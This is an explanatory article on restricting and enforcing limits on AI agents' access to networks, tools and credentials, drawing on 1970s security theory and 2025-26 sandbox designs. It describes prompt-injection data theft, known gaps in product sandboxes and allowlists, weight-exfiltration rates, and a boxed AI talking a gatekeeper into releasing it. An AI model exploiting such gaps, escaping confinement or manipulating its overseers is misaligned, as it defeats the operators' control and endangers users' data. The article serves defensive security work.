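# Restricting an AI System's Access to Computing, Networks and Tools, and Whether Such Limits Can Be Enforced

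## What an access restriction is and what makes it enforceable

An access restriction on an AI system is a limit on which networks, tools or computing resources the system can use. A company imposes one when it runs an AI coding assistant on a machine with no internet connection. So does a website that turns automated visitors away, or a cloud provider that declines to rent processors to a particular customer. Because an AI system is software, it can affect the world only through what people have connected it to, so limiting those connections is one way to limit the harm it can do. The hard part is enforcing the limit. A limit is enforceable to the extent that it prevents the barred access, or reveals a breach in time to act, without burdening the enforcer more than it will accept. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person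 at a shared terminal. Courts have faced a version of it since the 1990s when restricting offenders' use of computers.

### From a model's text to an executed action

A *model* is a trained program that turns input into output. In a language model both are text, and the numbers that define the model, its *weights*, are stored in files like any other data. A language model can only produce text, so ordinary software, called the *harness*, has to read that text and act on it. An *agent* is a model run in a loop by a harness that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A *tool* here is any program the harness will run for the model, such as a web search, a calendar query or a shell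 command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

In their running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first checks that the user is allowed to give the agent work. It then assembles a text containing standing instructions, the chat so far, stored facts such as the user's location, a description of every available tool, and the request itself. The model receives this text and returns output in a fixed format, naming the weather tool and its arguments. Nothing happens outside the machine running the model until the harness parses that output and starts the weather tool. The harness then appends the forecast to the text and sends the longer text to the model, whose next output is a request to write a file. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as done or the number of steps reaches a limit.

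An agent uses the network when the weather tool contacts a server, and often before that, because many agents send their text to a model running in a company's data centre. The agent can use only the tools that the harness lists and will execute, but if the list includes a shell command, the agent can run most of the other programs on the machine. Every turn of the loop uses computing power, because each pass through the model occupies processors, as do the programs that the tools start.

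### Why anyone limits access

The best-documented reason to restrict an agent's access is data theft. An agent that can read a person's mail and also send messages has all the access it needs to leak that mail. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven real attacks on agents, including ones that extracted data from Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. Many attacks of this kind rely on prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or an email and the model treats it as an instruction. Removing either the agent's access to private data or its means of sending data out prevents the leak, even if the model tries to follow the planted instruction.

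Access restrictions can also protect other people's machines, since an agent with an open connection can overload, alter or break into systems whose owners never agreed to deal with it. In testing, restrictions help keep the results informative, because an examiner who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem learns little if the agent can look up the answer. A developer also has reason to cut the paths between the outside and the machines that hold a model's weights, for agents as much as for staff, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware with none of the developer's restrictions. After misuse, an operator or a website may withdraw access from an agent or the person behind it, much as a court may bar someone from the internet after a crime committed there.

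How strong a limit must be depends on the reason for it. A developer protecting model weights needs a limit that holds every time, because nobody can take back a copied file. The examiner can tolerate a breach if she detects it and discards the result.

### Telling an agent and stopping it

The easiest way to limit an agent is to add a sentence such as "do not use the internet" to its standing instructions, which the harness passes to the model with the rest of the input. Pirch and colleagues found this sort of guidance in text files in the agents they examined, but they do not count it as enforcement. They describe it as "mediated by the LLM only" (the LLM, or large language model, is the model inside the agent), and text that arrives later can override it. The instruction makes some outputs less likely, but it does not affect what the harness does with an output once it arrives.

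Training a model never to do something is a stronger restriction than a written instruction, but it has the same weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues call it a statistical guarantee, meaning that the probability that it holds varies with the input and its context. If the model correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can concentrate on the other one percent. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with an ordinary processor feature that marks regions of memory as off limits for running code. That mark works every time, and they doubt that anyone could build a sound defence on one that only usually worked. They prefer to combine training with what they call deterministic enforcement points, which are checks that give the same answer however the request is worded.

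An enforced limit is one that works regardless of what the model outputs. A crude example is unplugging the network cable. Operators usually use a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where the harness executes the agent's actions and which contains only the files and connections the operator has put there. They often pair it with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations or actions, and refuse everything else, which is called *default deny*. The alternative is a *blocklist*, which lists what is forbidden and allows everything else.

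In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed default deny among eight design principles and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate destination off an allowlist, someone gets an error message and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. But when a dangerous destination is missing from a blocklist, the access succeeds, and in normal use nobody has any reason to notice.

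A limit also has to be one the agent cannot change. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X in any way. To answer, one must check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. The same checks apply to an agent. If the agent can edit its own allowlist, the list is closer to an instruction than to a limit, however strict its rules are.

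### Where a limit can sit

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around something valuable, with a guard at the door who checks identities. For an AI system, this check can happen in three places.

Access restrictions can be placed around the AI system itself, using sandboxes, filters on outgoing traffic and caps on processor use. The agent's operator controls all of these, so they can in principle cover every action the agent takes. But they exist only if the operator wants them. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) on a home computer can leave them all out.

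A resource's owner can restrict access at the resource itself, for example with a database that accepts only named users or a website that requires a login. This doesn't depend on the cooperation of the agent's operator, who may be careless or hostile. But it protects only that one resource, and the owner needs a way to tell an agent from a person.

An enforcer can also act through an intermediary, such as a cloud provider, an internet provider or a company that serves a model over the network. The traffic or computation passes through the intermediary's equipment, and the intermediary can cut a customer off from many things at once, though it neither runs the agent nor owns what the agent is trying to reach. It can observe only what passes through its equipment. The customer may also find another supplier, so the argument that bans weaken as access spreads starts to apply here.

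Law can back up a limit at any of these places. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers, but they allowed that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" might help enforce a limit.

### What the 1970s worked out

Most of the vocabulary for judging such limits comes from three documents published within about three years of each other. The earliest, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a single computer. Anderson pointed out that existing security was designed to keep outsiders out. On a shared machine, the dangerous person has a valid account and is entitled to write programs. An AI agent is in much the same position, and Pirch and colleagues base their whole analysis on this similarity. They compare the model to the untrusted user, the harness to the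 kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else), and tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel.

Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program refers to data, a device or another program, a mechanism checks that reference against a list of what the user behind it may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- it must be tamper-proof;
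- the system must invoke it every time, without exception;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Unless the mechanism meets the size condition, nobody can establish that it works correctly or that nothing bypasses it.

Anderson applied the conditions to a real system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. The system also failed the condition on tampering, since a number of teams had already broken in.

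Current agents still have this fault. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. This leaves the enforcement poorly protected against tampering, even in IronClaw, whose makers put security first. The researchers think well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses they found, so the problem is as much neglect as impossibility.

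Anderson also doubted that test attacks could show a system to be secure. No known team of hired attackers had yet failed to break into a system, and he argued that if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown. Similarly, a sandbox with no recorded escape may be sound, or nothing inside it may have tried hard to get out.

*Complete mediation*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, restates the "every time" condition as advice to designers. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If it stores the result of a check to save time, it must update that result when permissions change. For AI agents, it is hard to decide where to put the check. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish between actions, because the same click can post a comment or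 delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a research system, ceLLMate, that instead applies its rules to the messages between browser and website, which show what each action does.

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare its permissions once, but an agent's proper permissions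 change with each request and have to be worked out from ordinary English. Christodorescu and colleagues treat how to do this as an open research problem. Until it is solved, people will be tempted to grant broad permissions and leave them in place.

Controlling what information a program may receive does not control what the program then does with it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the *confinement problem*. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve it, but Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted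 or confined as well. For an AI agent, this rule covers every web service, add-on and other agent that it can call.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and whose figures could carry a message. Or it can use a *covert channel*, which was never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed. He believed that a careful designer could block all of these, but warned that doing so might take a lot of resources and that a customer who could accept some leakage would do better to cap its rate. Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, replied in 1975. As Purdue University lecture slides summarise him, designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency,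 but closing the covert ones brings an "unreasonable performance penalty". A sandbox worth using will therefore probably leak a little, and the practical question is how much leakage there will be.

### Boxing an advanced AI

Writers on advanced AI also considered confinement, but they asked whether people could contain a system far more intelligent than themselves, with goals that might be flawed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied the "Oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's shorter companion paper, lists these physical safeguards: a cage that blocks radio signals, no manipulators or moving parts, a concrete bunker, and explosives that a human gatekeeper could set off. Operators could also limit the Oracle to three answers ("yes", "no" and "undetermined") and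 reset it after each run so that it could not pursue long plans. Forty years earlier, Lampson had similarly required that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

The companion paper predicts that containment will fail through the gatekeeper. It cites role-playing experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI against people who stood to earn $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games with $10 at stake provide very little evidence of how often trained staff would give way, but they do show that the restriction depends on anyone with the power to release the AI. Armstrong also worries that an Oracle's answers might contain technology with hidden dangers, and that the economy might come to depend on the Oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off.

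Armstrong still thought boxing was worthwhile. An imperfect precaution removes some routes to harm, especially physical escape, and operators can add other precautions, such as checking a random sample of the Oracle's answers after it gives them. There is also a political argument that groups with opposed values would never agree on what a safe independent AI should do, but could agree that a safe Oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. Armstrong judged that people probably already knew how to confine an AI physically and that further study would bring little. That view looks optimistic after the incidents of 2026, partly because companies went on to build systems other than Oracles. An agent with a browser and a shell has an opening in its box by design, and the operator has to police that opening while the agent uses it.

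### Four tests for any limit

Anyone assessing an access restriction can ask whether it prevents the barred access, whether it detects a breach, whether a breach can be attributed to someone, and what burdens it imposes. These questions apply to legal restrictions, such as court orders, and to technical ones, such as sandboxes.

Prevention is the hardest thing to prove about an access restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder call it a negative requirement, because proving that a system stops all unauthorised use means proving that its designers foresaw every threat. Anderson's three conditions are the closest thing to a checklist for prevention. In practice, restrictions prevent unauthorised use to varying degrees.

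Detection can sometimes substitute for prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers but will wreck the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. An army that learns its battle plan was stolen can then draw up another. They added that this rarely works on computers, because a clever intruder can undo the damage and alter the records. Lampson similarly observed that a program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that does its job badly and produces wrong answers. Detection therefore requires a record that the agent cannot alter and someone who reads it in time to respond.

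Attribution means tying a breach to a particular agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Identification is harder when an agent works through a user's own accounts, because the log shows the user's name whether the person or the agent acted. A website owner who cannot tell whose agent broke in does not know whom to block or sue.

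An access restriction burdens both the party trying to get past it and the party enforcing it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the effort needed to get past it the work factor. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which may be plenty against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. A limit that is adequate against a person may therefore do little against software. Enforcing a limit slows machines, takes staff time and prevents the agent from doing some of its work. Saltzer and Schroeder include ease of use among their eight principles because people apply a protection correctly only when it fits the way they already work. An operator whose sandbox keeps interfering with the agent's job may turn the sandbox off.

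## Limiting network access

The makers of coding agents have published the most detail about network limits. These agents need a connection to download software and read documentation. To limit that connection, an operator has to decide which outgoing traffic, or *egress*, may leave the sandbox, and put a check where all outgoing traffic must pass.

### One request through a default-deny design

Suppose a coding agent needs a Python library that isn't on the machine. The harness runs pip, Python's package installer, inside a sandbox provided by OpenShell, an open framework from NVIDIA. Pip then tries to fetch the library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* documents each layer the request passes through.

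The sandbox runs in its own *network namespace*, a Linux feature that gives a group of programs a separate set of network connections. A single virtual cable connects this namespace to a *proxy*, a program on the host machine that relays traffic. The proxy acts as the *gateway*, the one point outside the agent's reach that all the agent's traffic must pass through. Most programs find the proxy through a setting, but a program that ignores the setting has no other route out. This layer handles only numeric addresses and ports (numbers that identify services on a machine).

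Next, pip asks the proxy for a connection to pypi.org on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy gets the calling program's identity from the kernel and compares the program file with a fingerprint taken at first use. If someone has replaced the file since then, the proxy refuses the connection. Otherwise, it connects only if a policy engine finds an entry that matches the host, port and program.

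The proxy looks up a name's numeric address only after the policy has allowed the name. This step needs its own filter because whoever owns a name decides where it points, so an allowed name could point to an address inside the operator's internal network. OpenShell always refuses addresses that belong to the machine itself. It accepts a private internal address only if the operator has explicitly allowed it, for example by listing that exact host.

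Web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can see little more than the host name and the amount of data. By default, OpenShell's proxy decrypts the traffic using a certificate that it creates for the sandbox and that programs inside are set to trust. If the operator has requested inspection of a destination, the proxy can read each request's *method*, such as GET for fetching something or POST for submitting it, and its *path*, the part of the web address after the host name. The proxy then forwards or refuses the request, and logs refusals for the operator to consult.

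| Layer | What it can see | A rule it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the sandbox | Numeric address and port | Connect only to the proxy |
| Name lookup | Host name and the address behind it | Refuse names that lead to internal addresses |
| Gateway, traffic encrypted | Host name, port, amount of data | Allow pypi.org on port 443 |
| Gateway, traffic decrypted | Method, path and contents | Allow GET, refuse POST |

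OpenShell's rules on methods and paths, shown in the last row, start in a mode that logs violations but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to check that the rules are right, then switching to blocking. If an operator writes a read-only rule and forgets to switch, OpenShell will log the agent's writes without blocking them.

Designers disagree about how to handle name lookup. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, checks the address just before it allows a connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges that this reduces the risk of a name changing its target but doesn't eliminate it. Eliminating it would require holding the connection to the address that passed the check. Sandlock, a research sandbox, looks up each allowed name once, at the start, and holds programs to those addresses. It therefore can't accept wildcards such as "any host under example.com",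 which have no single address to fix. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got a comparable filter only in version 2.1.284, according to Anthropic. Before that, its proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name gave.

### Why the check has to sit outside

Claude Code runs the proxy on the user's machine but outside the sandbox so that the agent's commands can't alter it, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the design. On Linux, sandboxed commands run in a namespace with no connection to the user's network. On a Mac, the operating system's sandboxing framework by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

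The rules for network access are stored in files, so a network limit depends on protecting those files from changes. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to its settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write. Users can turn off file isolation and keep the network limit, but Anthropic warns that a command could then change files that later commands run or read, and so give itself wider access the next time.

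A larger gap is that the sandbox covers only shell commands and whatever they start. Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside it and follows separate permission rules, so the list of allowed domains does not affect that tool. Add-on servers that Claude Code starts on the machine also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The sandbox therefore falls well short of complete mediation, although a user can close the gap by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

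Designs also differ in what happens when the sandbox can't start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has chosen a setting that makes it exit instead. Sandlock won't run on a Linux kernel too old to support its rules. Not running is safer, but it leaves the agent unusable on some machines, which gives a product with many users a reason to run commands unsandboxed by default.

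### From no cable to an open line

Physical disconnection is the strictest limit on network access. Without cables or radio links, data can enter or leave only on devices that people carry, and no software error can create a network connection. Disconnection also rules out most commercial agents, because the models they depend on run in a company's data centre. An operator who wants a disconnected agent needs the model's weights on site and enough processors to run them.

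In a sandbox with no internet access, the harness can still communicate with the model, but the commands it executes can't reach the internet. Codex's cloud version keeps most of the benefit of a connection by splitting the job into two phases. A setup script first runs with full internet access and installs what the project needs, and then the agent works offline. The setup script can use passwords and keys that the user has stored as secrets, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. This works well for packages that someone can list in advance, but it doesn't help when the agent discovers midway that it needs another one.

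The gateway with an allowlist, as in OpenShell, handles that case but leaves a permanent opening to the network. An operator can limit the opening to reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that restricts Codex's cloud agent to GET and two other HTTP methods meant for retrieving information. The agent can also be kept off live pages altogether, as in Codex's web search, which by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. This protects the agent from text planted on a page after it was indexed, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

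Even a request that only reads a page can send information out, because it transmits the page's address, which can carry text. The HTTP method is also only a rough guide to what a request does. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, uses POST even when it only downloads. With GraphQL, a common format for querying web services, whether a request reads or deletes data depends on its contents, so NVIDIA recommends a separate kind of inspection for it.

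Under open access with logging, the operator blocks no traffic and relies on detecting misuse. This does little to protect a customer database from theft, because the transfer is logged only as the data leaves. In an account of how it uses its Codex agent internally, OpenAI describes a stricter policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

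### What the products do by default

Defaults matter because many users never change them. These are the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA documented in 2026.

| Product | Network access at first use | What happens when the user opens it up |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Off for commands; web search uses OpenAI's index | Unrestricted, unless the user also turns on a filtering proxy |
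| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | User chooses an allowlist or full access |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off, so no network limit on commands | Not applicable; turning the sandbox on starts an empty allowlist |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other listed domains | User adds domains or chooses full access |
| OpenShell | All outbound traffic refused | Operator adds destinations one at a time |

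Codex has the stricter defaults of the two commercial agents, but turning on network access gives the agent's commands direct access to any destination unless the user also turns on filtering. The two settings are separate, and both are off by default. With both on, Codex blocks every destination by default, and its list of allowed destinations starts empty. The cloud version has remained offline by default since launch day, when Willison's *Codex agent internet access* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that access was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs". A Chinese edition of the documentation, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, still gave the same default in September 2026.

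When Claude Code runs on a user's own machine, its sandbox is off by default. Until the user turns it on, the system relies on permission rules and approval prompts, which limit tools more than network access. Once the sandbox is on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and each new domain requires a decision on whether to allow it.

Anthropic's new cloud environments start with network access limited to an allowlist that includes package registries. Several kinds of traffic bypass this allowlist. Requests to the code-hosting site GitHub go through a separate proxy, and traffic for connectors (links to outside services such as a company's document store) goes through Anthropic's own servers. Requests to most hosts for which the user has stored a key also bypass the allowlist. GitHub, connectors and these hosts remain reachable at every access level, so the agent is not offline even at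 the strictest one.

GitHub also puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall by default, with a recommended allowlist for downloading dependencies. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change. This is a sensible place for the warning because a reviewer is likely to see it there, whereas few people check logs.

### Sandlock and the price of a sandbox

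One reason people have traditionally left sandboxes off is that they are slow. A container, the usual way to package and isolate a program, takes a noticeable fraction of a second to start each time. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) try to remove this slowness for agents on a developer's own Linux machine, where a single task can involve dozens of short commands a minute.

Sandlock confines one command, or one stage in a chain of commands, without administrator rights. It limits which files the command can read and write, which hosts and ports it can reach, how it communicates with other programs, and how much memory and processor time it uses. Wang and Zheng separate rules that can be settled before the command starts from rules that depend on what it does while running. The kernel directly enforces the first kind, such as "never read the home directory". For the second kind, such as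 allowing connections only to certain hosts, the kernel pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it handed the original request back to the kernel, the program might change the destination after the check.

Many legitimate jobs require private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out, a combination that makes leaks possible. Sandlock lets a developer split such a job into a chain of commands, so that the stage handling untrusted text has no network and the stage with a network never sees the private data. A planted instruction that takes over one stage doesn't gain the data or network access withheld from that stage. Wang and Zheng note that a hijacked stage can still shape the data it passes along, and that Sandlock can't check whether the developer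 has split the job sensibly.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's limits with ten checks, each with a known right answer, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders or connecting to a host that wasn't on the list. All ten came out as the policy required. This is thin evidence of security, because only two of the checks concerned the network, the designers wrote the checks themselves, and none was an attack by somebody trying to get out. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, few enough for a person to read, which partly meets Anderson's condition on size. But its security also depends on the whole Linux kernel, which is far larger. Wang and Zheng treat kernel flaws as out of scope and recommend a small virtual machine for anyone running hostile code from many customers.

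The speed results are more convincing, though they come from one workstation:

- Starting a command took about 5 milliseconds longer than with no sandbox. Docker, the most common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish.
- Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference within the noise. Docker managed about 76 percent of the unsandboxed rate.
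- When the supervisor had to check each network message, a typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds.

At thirty commands a minute, those figures imply a total start-up time of about 8 seconds a minute under Docker and a fifth of a second under Sandlock. The added network delay looks large as a ratio, but it is only 35 microseconds, or about 0.035 percent of a tenth of a second, and a call to a language model takes at least that long. So on a developer's machine, processing time is no longer a good reason to go without a network limit. The remaining difficulties are setting up the limit and working within it.

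### An allowlist for installing packages

An agent that works on a Python project stored on GitHub has to install packages, fetch the latest code, and submit its changes for review. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) gives a sample policy for roughly this job, and a version of that policy needs to allow only four destinations, all on port 443.

| Destination | Program | Requests | Purpose |
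|---|---|---|---|
| pypi.org | pip | Read only | Find packages |
| files.pythonhosted.org | pip | Read only | Download package files |
| github.com | git | Read and write | Fetch and send code |
| api.github.com | gh (GitHub's command-line tool) | Read and write | Propose changes for review |

Allowing only these four destinations stops many attacks. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub bug report with a hidden instruction to run a script, which would send the description of the latest code change to a stranger's server. That server isn't among the four destinations, so the connection fails even if the model follows the instruction.

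Allowing the list's two read-only hosts also lets strangers' software into the sandbox, because anyone can publish a package on PyPI, and installing one can run code that its author wrote. The sandbox's network limits apply to that software too, which is a good reason to run the installer inside the sandbox rather than on the host machine.

An agent with access to GitHub can also publish data there, not just download code. If the agent followed a planted instruction to post private text in a public comment, the text would go to a permitted host. Anthropic names github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to create paths for stealing data. GitHub can also run a project's automated jobs on its own machines, whose internet access isn't restricted by the sandbox's allowlist.

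Once a service is on the list, the agent can use it as an intermediary to do whatever the service will do on request. The gateway lets the traffic through because the host name is approved, but it doesn't control what the service does next. Lampson's rule would require the operator to either trust GitHub or confine it, and no operator can confine GitHub.

Preset lists make the problem worse. A user who picks OpenAI's preset for common dependencies instead of compiling their own list allows access to 71 domains. Most belong to package registries and programming languages, but the preset also includes google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, which cover far more than software downloads.

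An operator can restrict what an intermediary allows by putting a more specialised gateway in front of it. The GitHub proxy that Anthropic runs for cloud sessions gives access to GitHub's programming interface only for repositories (project folders) attached to the session. It keeps the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine and blocks the deletion of branches, the parallel versions of a project. It also rejects every GraphQL request, which disables some standard GitHub commands, including those for managing bug reports. It doesn't restrict which branch the agent can update, so the user has to set that rule at GitHub. Building this gateway required detailed knowledge of GitHub, and another service would need its own version.

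The way a proxy checks hosts can also leave gaps. Claude Code's local proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name that the program supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic that follows. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and it advises users who need a stronger guarantee to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. The drawback is that the decrypting proxy then handles every password and private message that the agent sends.

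### Limiting how much can leave

Besides using an allowlist to restrict where data goes, an operator can cap outgoing volume to limit how fast it leaves. A cap is well suited to protecting model weights because they take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fills about one terabyte, or 1,000,000 megabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, copying it out takes 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 100 megabytes a second the same copy takes under three hours, and at 10 kilobytes a second it takes more than three years.

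The model's ordinary output is tiny compared with its weights. At about four bytes per word fragment, a link capped at 1 megabyte a second can carry about 250,000 fragments a second. A company can therefore let a lot of text out of the machines that hold the weights while making the weights slow to steal. Like the cap Lampson proposed, this one works even if the thief uses a channel nobody thought of, provided the channel passes through the capped link.

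A cap helps only if somebody notices the theft during the 11.6 days it would take. Without one, the theft could be over before anyone noticed. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic of all machines, because ten machines with separate allowances of 1 megabyte a second would complete the theft in 28 hours. Stealing a compressed, less accurate copy would take less time in proportion to its size. A cap also does not protect small secrets such as a password or a customer's address, which fit within any limit that leaves the connection usable.

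Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, as part of the stricter security it adopted with the release of Claude Opus 4. It described them as preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who was already deep in its systems. It also reported that setting a limit had the side benefit of making staff find out what data was leaving and why. The announcement gave no figure for the cap, so it can't be used to repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's own models or to judge how tight the limit is now.

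### Lost usefulness and upkeep

Some tools stop working behind a proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, and neither can plain ssh, the standard program for logging in to another machine. They don't use the proxy, which is the only way out of the sandbox. Docker doesn't work there at all, and on a Mac, neither does Git when it connects through ssh.

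The usual remedy is to exempt the tool. Anthropic provides a setting for listing exempt commands, which run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, including to the whole network. Anthropic cautions that if an exempt program acts on files in the project folder, the agent can write such a file and then have it run without limits. A developer in a hurry will probably write a broader exemption than the job needs.

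The list needs continual attention. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and it promises to update its preset list as software tools change. NVIDIA advises starting with a minimal policy and reading the log of refused requests to see what is missing. The complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder counted on to correct an allowlist mostly lengthen it, because people ask for destinations the agent needs but hardly anyone asks an administrator to remove one it has stopped using.

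Large organisations also have to keep their lists consistent. Anthropic gives each cloud environment its own list of allowed domains, and administrators can't push a central list to all of them. An organisation can instead create a shared environment with a standard list. On their own machines, developers can add domains to the company's list unless administrators lock it so that only administrators' entries count.

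## Limiting tools and credentials

A network allowlist determines which services an agent can reach, but not what it does there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing email, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send private data in a message that looks ordinary. To block that message and keep email usable, the operator has to limit individual actions by controlling which tools the agent can call, what arguments it can give them, and what credentials those tools use.

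### Four places to refuse a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this week's invoices in her mailbox and send the total to her accountant. The agent should be able to read the whole mailbox but send mail to only one address. Many harnesses get tools for tasks such as reading and sending mail through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server stands between the harness and the mail service. When the harness connects, the server returns a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The harness adds this list to the model's input and forwards the model's tool calls to the server, which contacts the mail service and returns the result.

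The operator can rule out a call in advance by not offering the tool. An agent that only summarises mail has no use for a sending tool, so the harness can drop it from the list and reject any attempt to call it. This is simple but all-or-nothing. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a model picks the tools for each task and removes the rest, but the agent could use the remaining tools for anything. This defence let through more attacks and blocked more legitimate work than rules about the arguments of tool calls did.

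A *policy engine* can make finer decisions. It is an ordinary program that checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules before the call reaches the server. For the invoice task, a rule could allow the sending tool only when the "to" field holds the accountant's address. A planted instruction that persuades the model doesn't change the result of this check. MCP's list of expected arguments can't replace these rules, because it usually specifies only that the address is text.

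The harness can also pause and show the proposed call to a person, who accepts or declines it.

Finally, the mail service checks the request's credential. This check works even if the harness and the MCP server are faulty, but it is only as precise as the permissions the service offers. Gmail has separate permissions for reading and sending mail, but none that limits sending to a single address. The accountant rule therefore has to go in the policy engine or in a tool whose code fixes the address. The agent also must not be able to read the credential. If it can open the file where the MCP server keeps its key, it can contact the mail service directly and bypass the policy engine.

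### Roles, attributes and capabilities

*Role-based* control attaches permissions to a job. An administrator defines a "mail assistant" role, which can read and send email, and assigns the agent to it. Roles are easy to audit, but this one lets the agent write to anybody. The administrator could define a narrower role that can write only to the accountant, then another for the next correspondent, but would soon have as many roles as tasks.

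*Attribute-based* control allows or refuses each request based on facts about it. A rule might allow sending a message if the recipient is the accountant, the mailbox belongs to the user who set the task, and the message contains nothing marked confidential. One such rule can cover many users. It works only if the facts are right, so information about the user and the data has to come from a source other than the model's output.

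*Capability-based* control gives the agent an unforgeable token, called a capability, for each permitted action. The invoice agent has one for reading the mailbox and one for emailing the accountant. It has no token for any other address, so it can't email anyone else. It can also give a helper agent only the reading token. The weakness is that a token keeps working after it is no longer needed, unless the issuer can cancel it.

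After attacking two commercial agent products with their makers' knowledge, IBM researchers Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argued in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that roles are too coarse for software that chooses its actions as it runs, under the influence of untrusted text. They recommend rules that account for who the user is, who owns the code, how sensitive the data is and what the current task requires. A role can still set an outer limit that no task may exceed.

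### Working out what a task needs

All three methods assume that somebody knows which permissions the agent should have. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that often nobody does for a general-purpose agent, because the right permissions change with each request. Analysing the program's code can't reveal them, since the agent puts together a new sequence of actions each time, and the request itself usually leaves out many details.

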